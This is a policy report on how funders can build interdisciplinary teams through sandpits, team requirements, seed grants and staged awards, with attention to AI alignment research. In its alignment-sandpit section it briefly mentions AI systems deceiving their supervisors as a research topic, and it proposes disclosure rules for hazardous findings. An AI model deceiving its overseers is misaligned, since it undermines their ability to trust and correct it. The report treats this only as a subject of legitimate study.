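The most damaging complaint about sandpits is that funders don't make their funding rules clear to participants. Maxwell, Benneworth and Siefkes report that the first Idélab invited researchers to spend days thinking freely about any combination of disciplines. But the money came from programmes for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and each funded project had to involve at least two of those. The detailed Norwegian call stated this rule, but the English version left it out, and the organisers played it down at the start of the event. Projects led from the humanities or social sciences had little chance. One participant said that next time they would be "less open-minded, and more targeted towards what the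 funders actually want".

Something similar happened at an Austrian sandpit on intelligent machines in 2018. The call stressed the human side of the subject, but the funding agency paid only for applied research that might lead to a product, which effectively excluded the more humanistic projects.

A funder can fairly reply that it has no right to spend a nanotechnology budget on history, but the rule did far more harm because participants learned about it only after spending days on ideas that it excluded. Funders can avoid this at no cost by publishing the rule in full, in every language of the call, and repeating it on the first morning. Maxwell and colleagues go further, arguing that funders should set aside some money specifically for cross-disciplinary work, so that the rules themselves become more open. The Norwegian council accepted the criticism and has tried to address it in later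 Idélabs.

Maxwell and colleagues also point out that funders often expect a more finished proposal than people who met on Monday can write by Friday. This favours teams using an idea that a member brought along, which is what a sandpit is supposed to get away from. A panel can allow for this by judging the question and the team, and letting the first few months of the grant pay for working out the method.

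### People who can't be away, and people who can't get a word in

EPSRC requires participants to stay for all five days because the groups and the judging develop throughout. Parents of small children, carers, people with certain health conditions and lecturers in the middle of term may have to turn down a place, so the rule may narrow participation even when the sandpit is meant to widen it.

The usual solution is to run a shorter event. In April 2024, a two-day sandpit at Loughborough University set out to increase the diversity of people leading EPSRC projects, with up to £60,000 for up to six proof-of-concept projects (Claire Scott, *Sandpit Event for Flexible Funding*, 2024). Later that year, 30 early-career academics from ten London universities, in fields ranging from anthropology to law, attended another two-day sandpit (Bournemouth University, *London universities bid generating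 sandpit*, 2024). Circle U. splits its event into an online session and a three-day meeting. The Scialog results suggest that shorter and partly online events can still produce teams, although nobody has directly compared a two-day sandpit with a five-day one.

A funder could also pay for childcare or for a carer to come along, and announce the sandpit's dates when it opens the call. Letting some people join by video while the rest are in the room is riskier. The Research Corporation decided against regular mixed meetings because it doubted that everyone would be on an equal footing. However, two participants who had to isolate did join remotely, found partners and wrote successful proposals.

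Sandpits reward confident speakers who can pitch to strangers without slides, and a loud senior engineer may settle a project's direction before a philosopher has worked out what the disagreement is. The Scialog research doesn't yet show how common this is. Zajdela and colleagues measured interaction by assuming that everybody talks equally, which they call unrealistic but convenient. Northwestern Engineering reports that the group is now studying how people take turns speaking.

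*A transdisciplinary approach to nuclear waste management*, a study of researchers working with a group of citizens, found that some people hesitated to speak in large discussions and that smaller groups led to more intensive exchanges. One member, who described herself as somewhat shy, said that the formal hand-raising in online workshops had helped her. Facilitators at a sandpit could similarly go round the table before opening a discussion, or have everyone write down an objection before anybody speaks. They could also require a different member of the team to give each pitch, so that mentors can see whether the team's psychologist, for example, can explain the project.

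### Teams that dissolve afterwards

When the sandpit ends on Friday afternoon, the teams return to other work in different cities. The winning teams have a proposal to write, but the others have nothing to keep them together. Circle U.'s first sandpit offered no funding, and its participants asked for some. Circle U. then set up the seed fund, open to participants in the 2023 event. Applications closed in January 2024, the organisers chose the winners in February, and the projects had to finish by the end of the year.

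EPSRC keeps the director involved after the event to advise and monitor the funded projects. Helping the losing teams costs less than it might seem, because the funder has already paid for the hard part, getting them to meet and agree on a question. Offering a few thousand pounds for two further meetings to any team that asks within a month would show which of them wanted to continue. Circle U.'s 2026 programme includes a similar follow-up, an online session about a month after the workshop where teams pitch to experts and get advice on applying for funding.

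### What an alignment sandpit has to settle beforehand

The first step is to choose a theme and describe it in ordinary language, as in any call to outsiders. "Scalable oversight" is the standard name for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided. The question "How can you check work that you couldn't have done yourself?" puts the same problem in words that could attract auditors, experimental psychologists, teachers, forensic scientists and philosophers who study trust in experts. A call could use both the term and the question.

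The funder then has to find out what it is allowed to pay for. A good test is to invent three projects and ask the finance office and the lawyers whether each would be eligible. One should be led by a philosopher and involve no computer code, and another should criticise the practices of an AI company. If either is ineligible, the call should say so, and the director should know six months before the 25 participants arrive.

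Access to AI systems also has to be arranged in advance. A team that wants to study debate between AI systems, for example, may need to retrain a model. It can do this without a company's permission if it uses a model that anyone can download and modify. If a project depends on a company's unreleased system, the company has to agree before the sandpit, or the team could win a grant for a project it can't start.

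Staff from AI companies will probably be the most knowledgeable mentors available. EPSRC doesn't let mentors receive money, but they can still have other conflicts of interest, such as having to rank a project that could embarrass their employer. Company staff could advise all the teams and leave the ranking of such projects to others. The ranking panel should also include people from the disciplines the funder wants to attract, since a philosopher who sees five engineers on the panel will pitch whatever engineers are likely to approve.

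Some findings in this field could do harm. For example, a team studying how AI systems deceive their supervisors may discover a way to cause that deception. The funder should tell applicants who would have to be informed of such a finding, who could ask to delay its publication and how long the delay could last. A junior psychologist whose next job depends on publications needs to know this before joining the team.

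The last thing to prepare is a seating plan that puts every engineer in a small group with every participant from another discipline. With 12 of each, this takes six rounds in groups of four, with two from each side. At half an hour a round, that is three hours of a five-day event. Each group should discuss what it would look like to work together, as groups do at Scialog, and the organiser should send out the list of groups a week before. Feig says that Scialog participants now know in advance whom they will meet and look each other up, so they have already thought about possible partnerships when they sit down.

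## Requiring mixed teams as a condition of funding

A sandpit takes a funder about six months to prepare, whereas adding "every team must include a social scientist" to a call takes a minute. Applicants then have to find each other, and some will do the minimum. Two computer scientists facing a deadline can ask a psychologist they know slightly to be named on the application, then carry on as before once the money arrives. A grant isn't a contract to work together, so they face no penalty for this.

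### What 58 cybersecurity teams did next

In *Post-award grant collaboration*, Basore, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) studied the NSF's EAGER grants, which fund early, risky research. In the NSF's cybersecurity programme, these grants went to interdisciplinary teams, whose members nearly always came from fields under different directorates (computing and the social sciences, for example, have separate ones). Between 2013 and 2019, 58 teams with 149 investigators won a grant, and 59% of the teams were pairs. The grants lasted two years and averaged about $219,000. A third of the investigators were computer scientists, and the next largest group, psychologists, made up 6%.

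Basore and colleagues searched CVs, Google Scholar and grant records up to the end of 2021. They counted every conference paper, publication and new grant involving two or more members of the same team. Their main finding is that nearly 90% of investigators went on to collaborate across disciplines.

The figure behind that headline covers only the 43 of 58 teams (74%) that produced anything together. Members of those teams appeared as authors in 61 different combinations, 87% of which crossed disciplines. The figure leaves out the 15 teams with no joint output, where token partners are most likely to be.

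A better figure is the share of all teams that produced something across disciplines. In 32 of the 58 teams, all the members shared credit for at least one piece of work, which counts because every team was mixed. Another 11 teams produced work only in smaller groups, which may have left out the member from another field. (One four-person team wrote a conference paper without its psychologist, who then wrote a journal article with just one of the others.) So between 32 and 43 teams, or 55% to 74%, produced something across disciplines. That is a good result for a rule nobody enforced, though it is well short of 90%.

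Small teams also inflate the 87%. If a computer scientist and a psychologist win a grant as a pair, anything they write together crosses disciplines. If the computer scientist stops working with the psychologist and publishes alone, the pair has no joint output and is left out of the calculation.

The share of the teams' joint output that crossed directorates rose from 34% before the awards to 67% afterwards. But the "after" period includes the grant itself, because extensions are so common that Basore and colleagues couldn't tell when each grant had ended. Teams that won in 2019 had only two years to publish, so nearly all their output presumably came from work the grant was paying for. These figures therefore can't show whether the teams kept working together after the funding ended.

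These results also can't show what would have happened without the rule. The NSF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so there is no comparison group, and 43% of the teams had produced something together before the award. Basore and colleagues conclude that earlier joint work predicts later joint work, but their numbers conflict. They report that 92% of the teams with earlier joint work continued, which would mean that only two such teams were among the 15 that produced nothing. They also report that 60% of those 15 teams, or nine, had worked together before. These figures can't both be right, and if nine is correct, teams that had worked together before were no more likely to produce joint work than new teams.

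The NSF paid for the study, and it resumed EAGER grants in cybersecurity partly because of the results.

### Joint papers, separate work

Basore and colleagues also invited all 149 investigators to an interview in 2020. Only 33 (22%) agreed, and they came from smaller teams than those who didn't. People whose collaborations had gone badly were probably less willing to be interviewed.

Nearly half of what the interviewees said had helped concerned relationships: liking each other, wanting the same thing from the project and meeting regularly. Another 38% concerned attitudes, such as curiosity about the other field. Only 14% was about money, time or working nearby. Those practical matters made up 43% of the comments on what got in the way. (The paper gives these as percentages of interviewees, but 47.96% isn't a possible share of 33 people, so they must be shares of comments.)

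The other complaints were about language and publishing. A computer scientist may use "model" to mean a simulation, while a psychologist uses it to mean a set of proposed relationships between variables. Computer scientists wanted conference papers, psychologists wanted journal articles, and scholars of English wanted books.

About 61% of interviewees said that each member of their team had collected data in a separate study and the team had then combined the results. Two thirds said their team hadn't merged its disciplines into a new approach, and only 21% met their partners in person every week. One interviewee described people who "pitch the proposal, and then they all go their separate ways". By this report's definitions, much of this work was multidisciplinary.

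Teams that integrated their work more closely didn't publish significantly more or less. The one clear association was that investigators who met more often in person wrote more articles together (a correlation of 0.58). But Basore and colleagues tested eleven correlations, and chance alone would produce a result that strong in about one such set in ten. The causation could also run the other way, since teams with a paper under way have more reason to meet.

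### When the application does the work

The Swiss Sinergia programme, which no longer runs as a separate scheme, does have a comparison group. Applicants had to apply as a team and show what they would gain by working together. Foray, Ayoubi and colleagues (2016), in *The SINERGIA Program*, evaluated almost the same applications that Ayoubi and colleagues later studied. Teams averaged just over four people and asked for about 1.7 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded 45% of them. A fifth of the teams covered only one discipline, so the team requirement did not always produce mixed teams.

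Among pairs of co-applicants, 36% of the funded ones later published together, compared with 26% of the unfunded. After adjusting for factors including the applicants' records and the size of the request, Foray and colleagues estimated that the grant raised the rate by about 16 percentage points. They suggest that winners may put all the co-applicants on a paper to prove to the funder that they have collaborated, so part of this increase may not reflect real collaboration.

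Applicants, whether or not they won funding, also published more than similar scientists who never applied. Foray and colleagues matched each applicant with an author who worked in Switzerland, cited the same literature and published about as much, chosen from 167,060 authors in the 100 journals that Swiss scientists favour most. Both groups averaged about 1.35 articles a year in those journals before the application. Afterwards, the applicants averaged 1.99 and the others 1.43. The applicants gained 0.64 articles a year and the others 0.09, a difference of 0.55, or about 40% of the applicants' earlier output.

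Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin summarise the later analysis in *It's not the winning but the taking part that counts*. It found that applicants published 43% more papers over the five years after applying and drew on a 36% wider range of references. Their work also received 33% fewer citations, which Ayoubi and colleagues think may be because applicants moved into new subjects. That would fit the pivot penalty, the drop in citations that Hill and colleagues found when researchers move into unfamiliar areas.

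If applying has this effect, a team requirement affects everyone who applies, not only the teams that get funded. To write a proposal together, two people have to choose a question, read some of each other's literature and find out whether they work well together. They keep all of this even if the funder rejects the proposal. Ayoubi and colleagues suggest that advertising a call more widely could do as much as adding money to it, and that funders could refund the costs of unsuccessful applications that reach a set standard.

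There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Applicants may have published more because they had a good idea, which the matching couldn't pick up. Writing any proposal, with or without a team, might also make a scientist more productive, and the study has no group of people who applied for grants alone to test this. Finally, the study measures individual output, so an applicant who publishes 43% more papers may be writing them with people outside the team.

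Applying to Sinergia was probably more useful than applying elsewhere, for two reasons. The paperwork was light, so most of the work of applying was scientific, and applicants with a 45% chance of 1.7 million francs will plan the project seriously. In the first round of UKRI's cross-council scheme, fewer than 4% of outlines led to an award. At those odds, a sensible team might spend an afternoon on its outline and learn very little from it.

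The gap that matters most to an alignment funder is that Foray and colleagues excluded the humanities and social sciences, which had supplied 19% of applications. They did so because the publication database covers books poorly. The best evidence on the effects of applying as a team therefore contains no applications from the disciplines an alignment funder would be trying to attract.

### Universities and disciplines

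Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 projects that the NSF had supported in 1998 and 1999 (*Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, 2003). Projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many successes as the others, but those whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer successes.

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), the later study of 491 projects, found that projects did better when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge. Projects spread over more universities did less of both, which statistically accounted for their weaker results in producing knowledge, building tools and training students.

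Distance makes coordination harder. Collaborators have fewer chance conversations, know less about what others are doing, and face more delays and misunderstandings, according to slides from a talk by Cummings published by the team-science network INSciTS (2010). Universities also differ in which journals they respect and what they promote people for.

The finding about disciplines is less solid than the one about universities. A sample of 62 projects is small enough to miss moderate harm, and the investigators reported their own successes. Noshir Contractor reports in slides on i2Insights (2026), a website about research on complex problems, that working across universities hurt results more when a project involved more than one discipline. A 2008 study by Cummings and Kiesler (abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*) also treats disciplinary difference as a barrier.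 Among 3,911 pairs of collaborators, it found that distance and disciplinary difference did less damage to pairs who had already worked on a project together. A mixed team in one building or a team of economists in four cities may be fine, but a mixed team that is spread across sites and has not worked together before has all three problems.

These studies can't rule out that ambitious projects both recruit from more universities and fail more often. They also describe research done before video calls were common, although most researchers presumably learned during the pandemic that video calls do little for people who don't yet know each other.

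### Who applies with whom

Researchers who choose their own collaborators tend to choose people they know. *Understanding the assembly of interdisciplinary teams and its impact on performance* (Lungeanu, Huang and Contractor, 2013) covers 1,103 proposals to two interdisciplinary NSF programmes. Researchers were more likely to apply together if they had already written papers together or had cited each other's work. Members of successful proposals also tended to be earlier co-authors, but they had cited each other less.

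Reviewers may prefer teams whose members trust each other but don't all draw on the same literature, though this is only a guess. Success here means winning the grant, so the result reflects reviewers' preferences, not the quality of the research. It should still worry a funder that wants new partnerships, because an interdisciplinary call attracts people who have already worked together, and its reviewers then favour them.

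### Choices in writing the rule

Two disciplines are usually enough. In Sinergia, the number of disciplines in an application made no detectable difference to whether two co-applicants later published together, so there is little sign that more disciplines do harm, but none of these studies shows that more do good. Michigan's MCubed programme asks for three people, few enough for everyone to talk to everyone else, whereas nine disciplines make 36 pairs to keep in touch. Misra, Rippy and Grant assessed their own nine-discipline project on salt in fresh water. They write in i2Insights' *Setting up your team for knowledge integration* that the ideas combining disciplines came from small groups or from one person thinking alone, not from whole-team discussions.

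A high minimum also encourages padding. If a call requires five disciplines, a team that needs only three will add two more to qualify. A minimum of two is harder to fake on a small grant, because if one partner is a token, the other has to do all the work.

None of these studies tests whether giving each partner a budget helps. The argument for it is practical, because a psychologist who can hire a research assistant doesn't need an engineer's permission to run a pilot, and a partner with no money is easy to ignore. But separate budgets also make it easy to run two separate studies and just put the results together at the end, as most of the cybersecurity interviewees had done. A funder could give each partner a budget and also require one shared post, such as a researcher both partners supervise.

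*Whether the partners must be new to each other.* In Sinergia, having published together before raised the chance of doing so again by about 55 percentage points, over three times the effect of winning the grant. Choosing previous co-authors should therefore give a funder a higher success rate, but the grant itself may make more difference to new partners. In Foray and colleagues' simpler analysis, a grant added about 15 points for pairs who had never published together and only about 5 for pairs who had. With more controls the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

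Requiring every pair in a team to be new collaborators would exclude people who have spent years learning each other's vocabulary. Requiring only one new link across disciplines would let two engineers with ten joint papers qualify by adding a philosopher, who would then be outnumbered by close collaborators. It may be simpler to reserve some of the awards, perhaps half, for teams whose engineers have never published with the members from other fields, and to judge old partnerships separately.

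Sharing a site helps teams work together, though the evidence is mixed. Sinergia applicants at the same institution were about 9 percentage points more likely to publish together, and two thirds of the cybersecurity teams were at a single university. *Coordination and Success* also found that mechanisms for bringing distant researchers together in person made up for some of the harm from distance. But *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams*, a survey of biologists, mathematicians, physicists and sociologists, linked distance with more coordination problems and found that face-to-face meetings didn't significantly reduce them. People who used email more reported fewer of these problems.

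A single-site rule would also limit every engineer to philosophers at the same university, most of whom won't be interested in AI. Capping small projects at two institutions is more sensible. The funder can pay for one partner to spend a week each term at the other's workplace, and ask applicants to say who is responsible for what, since Cummings and Kiesler found that this predicted results.

### Signs of a token partner

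Nobody has measured how common token partners are. Fifteen of the 58 cybersecurity teams produced nothing together, but some of those projects will have failed despite real collaboration. A team can also publish jointly while one member does almost nothing. The signs below require judgement, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where a funder can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
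| The partner joined in the last week | A question on the form about when the partners first discussed the idea | An earlier partner dropped out |
| The research plan would work just as well without the partner | The proposal | The page limit squeezed out the detail |
| The partner has 2% of a working week and no money | The costings | The partner's university already pays for research time |
| The same person is on five bids | A comparison of all the applications | Few people in that field are willing |
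| Only the engineers can explain the partner's part of the project | An interview | The partner is shy or junior |
| The partner's name is on every paper but never beside a particular task | Progress reports | The team records contributions carelessly |

The second sign is the most useful, and reviewers can check it by asking what the team could still do without one of its members. For example, a proposal to train a model to explain its answers might include a psychologist who will "advise on user studies". Without the psychologist, the engineers could still train the model and ask some users whether they like the explanations. In a different version, the psychologist expects people to trust a fluent explanation even when it is wrong, and the team trains the model on the cases where this happens. Without the psychologist, the engineers would not know which cases to train on.

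The same test applies to the engineers. If their part could be removed without loss, the proposal is a psychology study that includes an engineer in name only. A token engineer attracts less suspicion because the engineer usually leads the bid.

### A co-investigator rule for alignment

An alignment funder should require teams to include a social scientist or philosopher as a co-investigator only when the research question is partly about people. A co-investigator shares responsibility for a grant with the principal investigator, who leads it. The rule suits questions such as whether a judge can tell an honest AI from a dishonest one, what a system should do when its users disagree, or how much supervision staff really give a system that is right 99% of the time. A team trying to prove a theorem about how neural networks learn doesn't need an ethicist, and if the call requires one, the team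 will find one and waste that person's time. The funder should therefore choose the questions first, then open a separate call for them with the rule attached.

The funder then has to define who counts as a social scientist or philosopher. A department name isn't enough, for the same reasons that Italy classifies academics into 370 fields. Having read some philosophy isn't enough either, since many engineers have. One workable definition is a doctorate or a current post in a social science or philosophy, plus at least one publication in that field in the last five years. This test will exclude a few good people, so the funder should let applicants argue for an exception in a paragraph.

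Willing partners will be scarce. If 60 engineering groups apply and 25 philosophers are interested, the keenest philosophers will end up on several bids each. Limiting everyone to two bids prevents this, but the engineers with the fewest contacts will then find nobody. The funder can publish a list of interested people when it announces the call, with a sentence from each on the problem they want to work on. It can also set the deadline four to six months later, since with less time the requirement mostly rewards teams that already exist.

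A required budget share is usually better set as a percentage of staff costs than of the total, because alignment projects can spend a lot on computing. Suppose a £500,000 project spends £200,000 on computing, £240,000 on staff and £60,000 on everything else. A rule that the psychologist must control 30% of the total would give them £150,000, well over half the staff budget. Thirty per cent of staff costs is £72,000. If an experienced researcher costs about £90,000 a year, that pays for two days a week over two years, which is enough to do substantial work. A philosopher may need only time, in which case most of the money should go to their department to pay someone else to do their teaching.

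The main disagreement for a mixed team to settle in advance is where to publish. A paper at a machine-learning conference may do little for a philosopher's promotion, and a long article in a philosophy journal may take two years to appear, by which time the engineers will have moved on to a different model. To check that applicants have discussed this, funders could ask them to name one paper they plan to write together, and to say where they would submit it and what credit each person's department would give them for it.

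The form should otherwise be short. If writing the proposal is what brings people together, it should focus on the research question, the method and what each partner would do. The funder can ask only the winners for data-management plans and letters of support.

Six months into each project, the funder can ask each partner separately what the project is trying to find out and what the team has done differently because of the other partner. The answers needn't match word for word. But if the engineer describes an experiment and the philosopher describes a reading group, they are probably not working on the same project, and the funder can learn this before the final report.

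## Seed grants and staged funding

A team of philosophers and engineers can meet every requirement in a call and still find, six months later, that it has nothing to work on together. A funder that starts with small grants, rather than committing £500,000 to each team at the outset, can support more teams with the same money and lose less on each failure. The University of Michigan's MCubed programme went further, giving teams $60,000 each without reading a proposal.

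### How MCubed worked

Three engineering professors started MCubed in 2012. Each eligible professor received a virtual token worth $20,000 and could post an idea on the programme's website. When three professors from at least two units put their tokens into the same idea, they formed a "cube" and had $60,000 to spend over a year. According to *Mcubed*, a set of slides by co-founder Mark Burns, the university's central budget paid a third of the cost, and the professors and their units paid the rest.

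The founders thought the method kept a form of peer review, because each professor could join only one cube per cycle and had to give up other ideas to do so. The limit also gives professors a reason not to be token partners, since a psychologist who lends her name to a friend's project can't join a better one until the next cycle. Burns estimates that a new team could start about two days after forming, compared with about a year by the usual route.

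In the first round, in November 2012, 127 teams applied for 50 grants, according to the University of Michigan's *On Twitter* (2012). A committee chose among them "semi-randomly", making sure that every school and college had a project and drawing lots where a school had several. The Michigan Daily (2012) described the selection in the same terms when a second round of 150 grants opened in December. In the university's later accounts, each new team receives its money without a draw. But *MCubed Flat on Interdisciplinarity?*, an analysis of the programme's first two years, describes the money as distributed by lottery, so it isn't clear whether the draws continued. By November 2013, 222 teams had grants.

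The November draw left 77 teams that had formed, applied and lost largely by chance. Most evaluators of seed grants lack such a comparison group, but nobody appears to have compared these teams with the winners. The comparison would have been difficult because the university reopened applications a week after the draw, with three times as many grants on offer. Many of the 77 presumably had their money by the new year, so a study would mostly have compared teams funded in November with teams funded in January. To learn from a lottery, a funder would need to make the losers wait longer, perhaps a year, and state this in the call for applications.

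MCubed did bring some new people together. The University Record, the university's own newspaper, reported after a year that over 70% of participants were working with at least one new collaborator. But 80% of the teams had two members from the same department, according to *MCubed Flat on Interdisciplinarity?*. (Its "departments" are broad, and one of them covers all the natural sciences, so some of these pairs may have been a physicist and a biologist.)

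The requirement for matching money also favoured some subjects. Art and design had 37 professors and could afford to support only three projects, while the natural sciences could support 100 of their 108 professors. An alignment funder that asks for matching money will probably exclude philosophers in the same way.

### What the returns show

The University of Michigan's *MCubed program impact revealed* (2014) reported that, after two years, the $14 million programme had brought in $20 million in additional grants, all from 31 projects, or about one in seven. Another 32 proposals were awaiting a decision. The university's *Rapid research funding experiment triples its money* (2017) later reported that the programme's $30 million had led to $94 million across 476 projects.

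Other universities report similar figures. Tufts Collaborates, a seed programme at Tufts University, gives teams between $500 and $50,000 for a year and prefers people who haven't worked together before. Tufts Now's *The Power of Collaboration* reports that the programme had spent $5 million on 115 projects, which were set to receive about $11 million in outside funding. Many American medical schools also award pilot grants, which are seed grants for clinical research. *Evaluating a CTSA-funded pilot grant program* (Morozumi, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes 933 of them at the University of North Carolina.

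| Programme | Seed money | Later money | Later money per $1 | How many succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCubed, 2014 | $14 million | $20 million | $1.40 | 31 of 222 projects |
| MCubed, 2017 | $30 million | $94 million | $3.10 | No figure |
| Tufts Collaborates | $5 million | $11 million expected | $2.20 | About a dozen applications |
| North Carolina pilots | $23.4 million | $219 million | $9.36 | No figure |

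The sevenfold difference between North Carolina's and Michigan's ratios is not a reliable measure of how good their grants were. Medical grants are large, so a programme made up mostly of doctors will have a higher ratio than one that includes musicians. The ratio also rises with time. MCubed had brought in just over $4 million after one year.

A few projects can bring in most of a seed programme's external funding. Davis, Soltis and colleagues (2020) report in *Seed Funds Leverage External Awards for Research in Natural Resources* that one University of Florida programme brought in $52 for every dollar of seed funding, mainly because one team won over $7 million to study a forest tree. Most of the other winners brought in nothing within three years.

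The bigger problem is that professors raise outside money even without seed grants. The 222 Michigan teams had 666 members. At the University of Miami, winners of a similar team grant averaged about $286,000 each in outside grants over four years. At that rate, 666 professors would raise about $190 million in four years with no seed money. The $20 million is small by comparison, so MCubed's ratio depends heavily on which of its members' grants the university credits to the programme.

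Michigan's own example shows how hard it is to decide how much later funding to credit to a seed grant. A doctor, a computer scientist and a microbiologist used MCubed money to start studying hospital infections, and later won $9 million from the NIH, nearly a tenth of all the funding credited to MCubed by 2017. They were already considering an NIH proposal when they formed their MCubed team. The doctor, Vincent Young, says the seed money was "the spark that made it happen" because the team could show the NIH that it had started work. If he is right, the grant deserves credit for raising the team's chances, but the ratio of later funding to seed money includes the full $9 million.

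Evaluators also have to decide whose follow-on grants to count. A Manitoba health foundation spent C$1.9 million on new investigators. *An output evaluation of a health research foundation's enhanced grant review process* reports a net return of about C$9 per dollar when counting only national grants the researchers led, and about C$34 when including those on which they were co-applicants. Tufts names four follow-on grants, each won by a different professor, but doesn't say whether any of their seed-grant partners shared in the money.

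Even a ratio that measured cause and effect would mean less to an alignment funder than to a university. NSF money is a clear gain for Michigan, but if the NSF has a fixed budget, another university's team goes without, and the world gains only if Michigan's project was better.

### Whether the winners were already ahead

Ahn, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Encouraging Innovation*, asked whether Miami's U-LINK programme had simply picked professors who were already doing well. They matched its 63 winners with colleagues of the same rank, experience and discipline, some of whom had won ordinary internal grants, and found no significant difference between the groups in publications, citations or grant income.

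The study is too small to settle the question. Only 31 of the winners were tenured or on the tenure track. A comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect a gap in h-index (the number of papers, h, that have each been cited at least h times) only if it was at least about 12 points, and the winners' average was 18. Ahn and colleagues also conclude that reviewers should give less weight to applicants' records because past productivity doesn't predict success, but they measured what people had done before the grants, not what the teams achieved afterward.

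U-LINK winners and matched winners of other internal grants were alike on most measures, but the U-LINK winners had submitted an average of 11.6 outside grant proposals, compared with 5.2 for the others. That difference matters most for follow-on funding, because someone who submits twice as many proposals will tend to win more outside money, with or without a seed grant.

### Studies with a comparison group

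Few evaluators of seed grants have compared winners with rejected applicants, although many could have. North Carolina's reviewers scored 2,783 applications in ten years, and about 1,400 applicants never got a grant. The programme could have compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, but Morozumi and colleagues report only on the winners.

*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* compares winners of a Harvard training award with unsuccessful applicants. The awards went to individual clinical researchers, so the study is only a rough guide to team grants. It reports that 72% of the winners it analysed later won NIH funding, compared with 58% of unsuccessful applicants, while the two groups published about equally often. The analysis excludes people who won NIH funding in the first year, who made up 9% of the winners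 and 2% of the unsuccessful applicants. A year is hardly long enough for a training award to lead to an NIH grant, so the winners were probably ahead from the start, which probably explains some of the 14-point gap.

A lottery avoids this problem. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among proposals that reviewers judged good enough. Researchers followed 88 applicants for almost four years. The winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers, with an interval from 33% fewer to 39% more. The result is inconclusive, according to the University of Oxford summary of the trial.

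Evidence also suggests that winning one grant helps people win the next for reasons unrelated to their research. The Scientist reported on a study of early-career grants by Thijs Bol and colleagues. Applicants just below the funding line won half as much money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for fewer grants afterwards. A seed funder can address this cheaply by writing to applicants it narrowly rejects and encouraging them to apply elsewhere.

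The best comparison for teams comes from Sinergia, the Swiss programme, though its grants were far larger than seed money. The share of applicants who published with a co-applicant rose after they applied, from 37% to 71% among winners and from 42% to 61% among losers. Comparing teams just above and just below the funding line would have been more convincing, but Ayoubi and colleagues couldn't do so because the committee gave each application one of six grades and didn't rank those with the same grade.

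### A small award, then a large one

The best-known example of staged funding is the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. It gives firms a first award of about $150,000, and about nine months later the winners can apply for about $1 million more. The economist Sabrina Howell studied the programme at the Department of Energy, which ranks its applicants. She compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, controlling for their rank.

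Winning the small award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. Howell (2017), *Financing Innovation*, also reports large gains in patents and revenue, and stronger effects for firms that were short of money. The award seems to have worked by paying for firms to build prototypes rather than by impressing investors.

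Counting every winner that raised venture capital would overstate the programme's effect, because about ten of the 19 firms in every hundred that raised it would have done so anyway. Nobody knows whether the same proportion holds for MCubed's $20 million, but if it does, the grants caused about $9.5 million of it, less than the $14 million they cost.

The $1 million award had no measurable effect beyond a small rise in patents weighted by citations. Howell, in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, attributes this partly to who applied. Nearly 40% of first-stage winners did not apply, and firms with venture capital were over-represented among the non-applicants. Applicants had to keep their business strategy and be no more than half owned by investors, which kept out many firms that had learned something from the first stage or attracted other backers.

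Howell's result doesn't show that large grants are useless, because it covers only what $1 million added for firms that already had the first award, still wanted more government money and could meet the conditions. A second award is probably more valuable to academic teams. A firm with a good prototype can go to investors, but a philosopher and an engineer with a good pilot study can only apply for another grant. A firm also exists before it applies, whereas a new academic team may be two people who barely know each other.

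Firms and academics may differ less in research output. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026) finds that firms with NIH small-business grants produce patents and clinical studies at a rate comparable to the NIH's standard academic grants. This finding is not evidence about collaboration or staging, though.

The lessons that apply best to AI alignment concern funding rules. Money matters most to people who can't get it elsewhere, so there is a case for giving seed grants to a philosophy lecturer before a professor with a large laboratory. A team should be free to change its plan between stages. Letting applicants choose the problem also seems to help. Howell and three colleagues studied the US Air Force's SBIR program, which ran open competitions alongside ones with narrow technical topics. Winning an open competition increased patenting, venture capital and military use of the technology,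 while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of them.

### The Convergence Accelerator

The NSF's Convergence Accelerator is the nearest thing to SBIR for mixed research teams. NSF's *Program Model* describes a nine-month first phase with up to $750,000. Teams take a course in design, teamwork and pitching, and share expertise while competing. They then pitch to the NSF, which picks the teams that continue. According to Science Societies' *National Science Foundation's Convergence Accelerator*, the second phase provides up to $5 million over 24 months, by the end of which teams should have something that can continue without NSF money.

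There doesn't appear to be any published evaluation of whether this two-phase funding works. In its evaluation plan for 2022, NSF (2021) proposed to ask how the training had helped researchers develop new abilities, which would evaluate the training rather than the two phases. *NSF's Convergence Accelerator End of Year Survey* asks teams to estimate how many people will be using their solution in three years, with options from tens to millions, but teams that hope for more money have a reason to estimate high. NSF could get better evidence by checking which of the teams that stopped after nine months were still working together three years later. That would show what the first phase achieves by itself.

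### How many teams should go on

Staged schemes vary a good deal in how much they offer and how many teams they drop.

| Scheme | First award | Next award | Who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR | About $150,000 | About $1 million | Nearly 40% of winners didn't apply |
| Convergence Accelerator | Up to $750,000 | Up to $5 million | Teams picked after a pitch |
| U-LINK | $40,000 | $150,000, renewable for a second year | Six of the first 11 teams |
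| Community health partnerships | About $4,300 | About $13,400 | Three of 19 |

(The last row comes from *Addressing barriers to sustainable academic-community partnerships through Community Health Grants* and shows averages. Its first award pays for researchers and local organisations to get to know each other.)

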